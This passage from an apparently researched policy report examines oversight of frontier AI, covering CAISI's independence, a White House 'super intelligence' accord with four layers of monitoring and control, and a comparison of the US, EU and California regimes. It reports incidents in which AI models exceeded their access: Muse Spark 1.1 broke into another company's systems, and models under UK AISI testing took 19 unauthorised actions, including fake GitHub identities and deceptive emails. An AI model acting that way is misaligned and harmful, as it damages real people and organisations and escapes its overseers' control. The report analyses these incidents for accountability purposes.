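Developers may have few auditors to choose from when Illinois' yearly audits begin in 2028. Irregular, the contractor whose tests led to the Google and Anthropic break-ins, also worked for Meta. Nolan reports that one of Irregular's set-up errors gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model used it to break into another company's systems.

### The independence of government testers

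CAISI exists by executive decision rather than by law, so a commerce secretary can reshape it, as Lutnick did. Its leaders have little job security, as the removal of Collin Burns as director after four days showed. This gives a director reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the White House or a company it favours. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding for this reason, but outsiders have had no new findings to examine since June.

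Congress could establish CAISI by law, with its own budget and a duty to publish. It could also give the director a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. Requiring a president to give reasons may not prevent a dismissal either. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and explanation that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued.

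Accountability also depends on which agency the testers work for. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its decisions. An intelligence agency may know more about cyberattacks, but it keeps most of its work secret, so legislators would find it harder to notice if it treated one company unfairly.

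Government testers can also cause incidents. Nolan reports that in July, during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. These included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It disclosed the actions and is adding real-time monitoring, but the reporting laws for developers don't set deadlines for government testers to report their own mistakes.

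### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a company can join one voluntary scheme without joining the other.

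IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including whether they enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor and makes sure the company acts on them.

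The accord entitles only the board committee to see the auditor's reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments, and none of them requires reports to be sent to the government or the public. A committee that learned of a serious failure could correct it without telling officials. The accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to work out standards together at regular meetings.

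Under the milestones set on 3 December, companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, so a company could hire an auditor before it has settled the standards to be checked. The promise about board committees is weaker, since CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January. If a company keeps to the last possible dates, the auditor will have 31 days to work before the committee meets, so the first reviews may contain little besides plans.

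Trump called the accord "morally binding", but officials announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case if a company advertised audits that never took place. California could also fine a large developer that put the accord's promises into its SB 53 framework and then broke them, but signing the accord doesn't oblige a company to put them there.

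Zuckerberg, who supports the accord, told reporters that "this is a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, companies would already have auditors and board committees.

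Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A class-action lawsuit now seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports, accusing it of breaking California's computer fraud law. The suit could force the company to hand over internal documents that no reporting rule covers.

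AP notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to. The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 also covered security testing and information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep those commitments. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article cites an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red-teaming and security but more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. If the accord follows the same pattern, companies will improve their internal controls faster than they open them to outside examination.

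### The four arrangements compared

In the table, "none known" means that the device doesn't appear in the published terms or in press accounts.

| Device | CAISI agreements | August framework | EU regime | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published procedure** | Outline only | No | Yes, in the AI Act and the Code | Yes, in the statute and the state's form |
| **Findings or reports the public can see** | None since June 2026 | None; the government is also withholding the names of trusted partners | Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments; incident reports stay confidential |
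| **Public-records requests** | Allowed, but FOIA protects confidential commercial information | Government has refused to release any of the text | Allowed, with a public-interest test for commercial information | Reports exempt |
| **Reports to legislators** | None known | None known | Commission must report on how the Act is working | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| **Reasons and appeal** | None known, though CAISI can't block a release | None known | Preliminary findings, a chance to reply and review by EU courts | Developer can defend itself in court if the attorney general sues |
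| **Whistleblower protection** | None known | None known | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Employees who assess or manage the relevant risks |
| **External check on developers** | CAISI's own tests | Government reviewers | Independent evaluators, unless the company justifies not using them | No audit required; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| **Independence of the authority** | No permanent legal basis | Officials from several parts of the administration | AI Office is part of the Commission, with powers set by law | State office and elected attorney general, with duties set by law |
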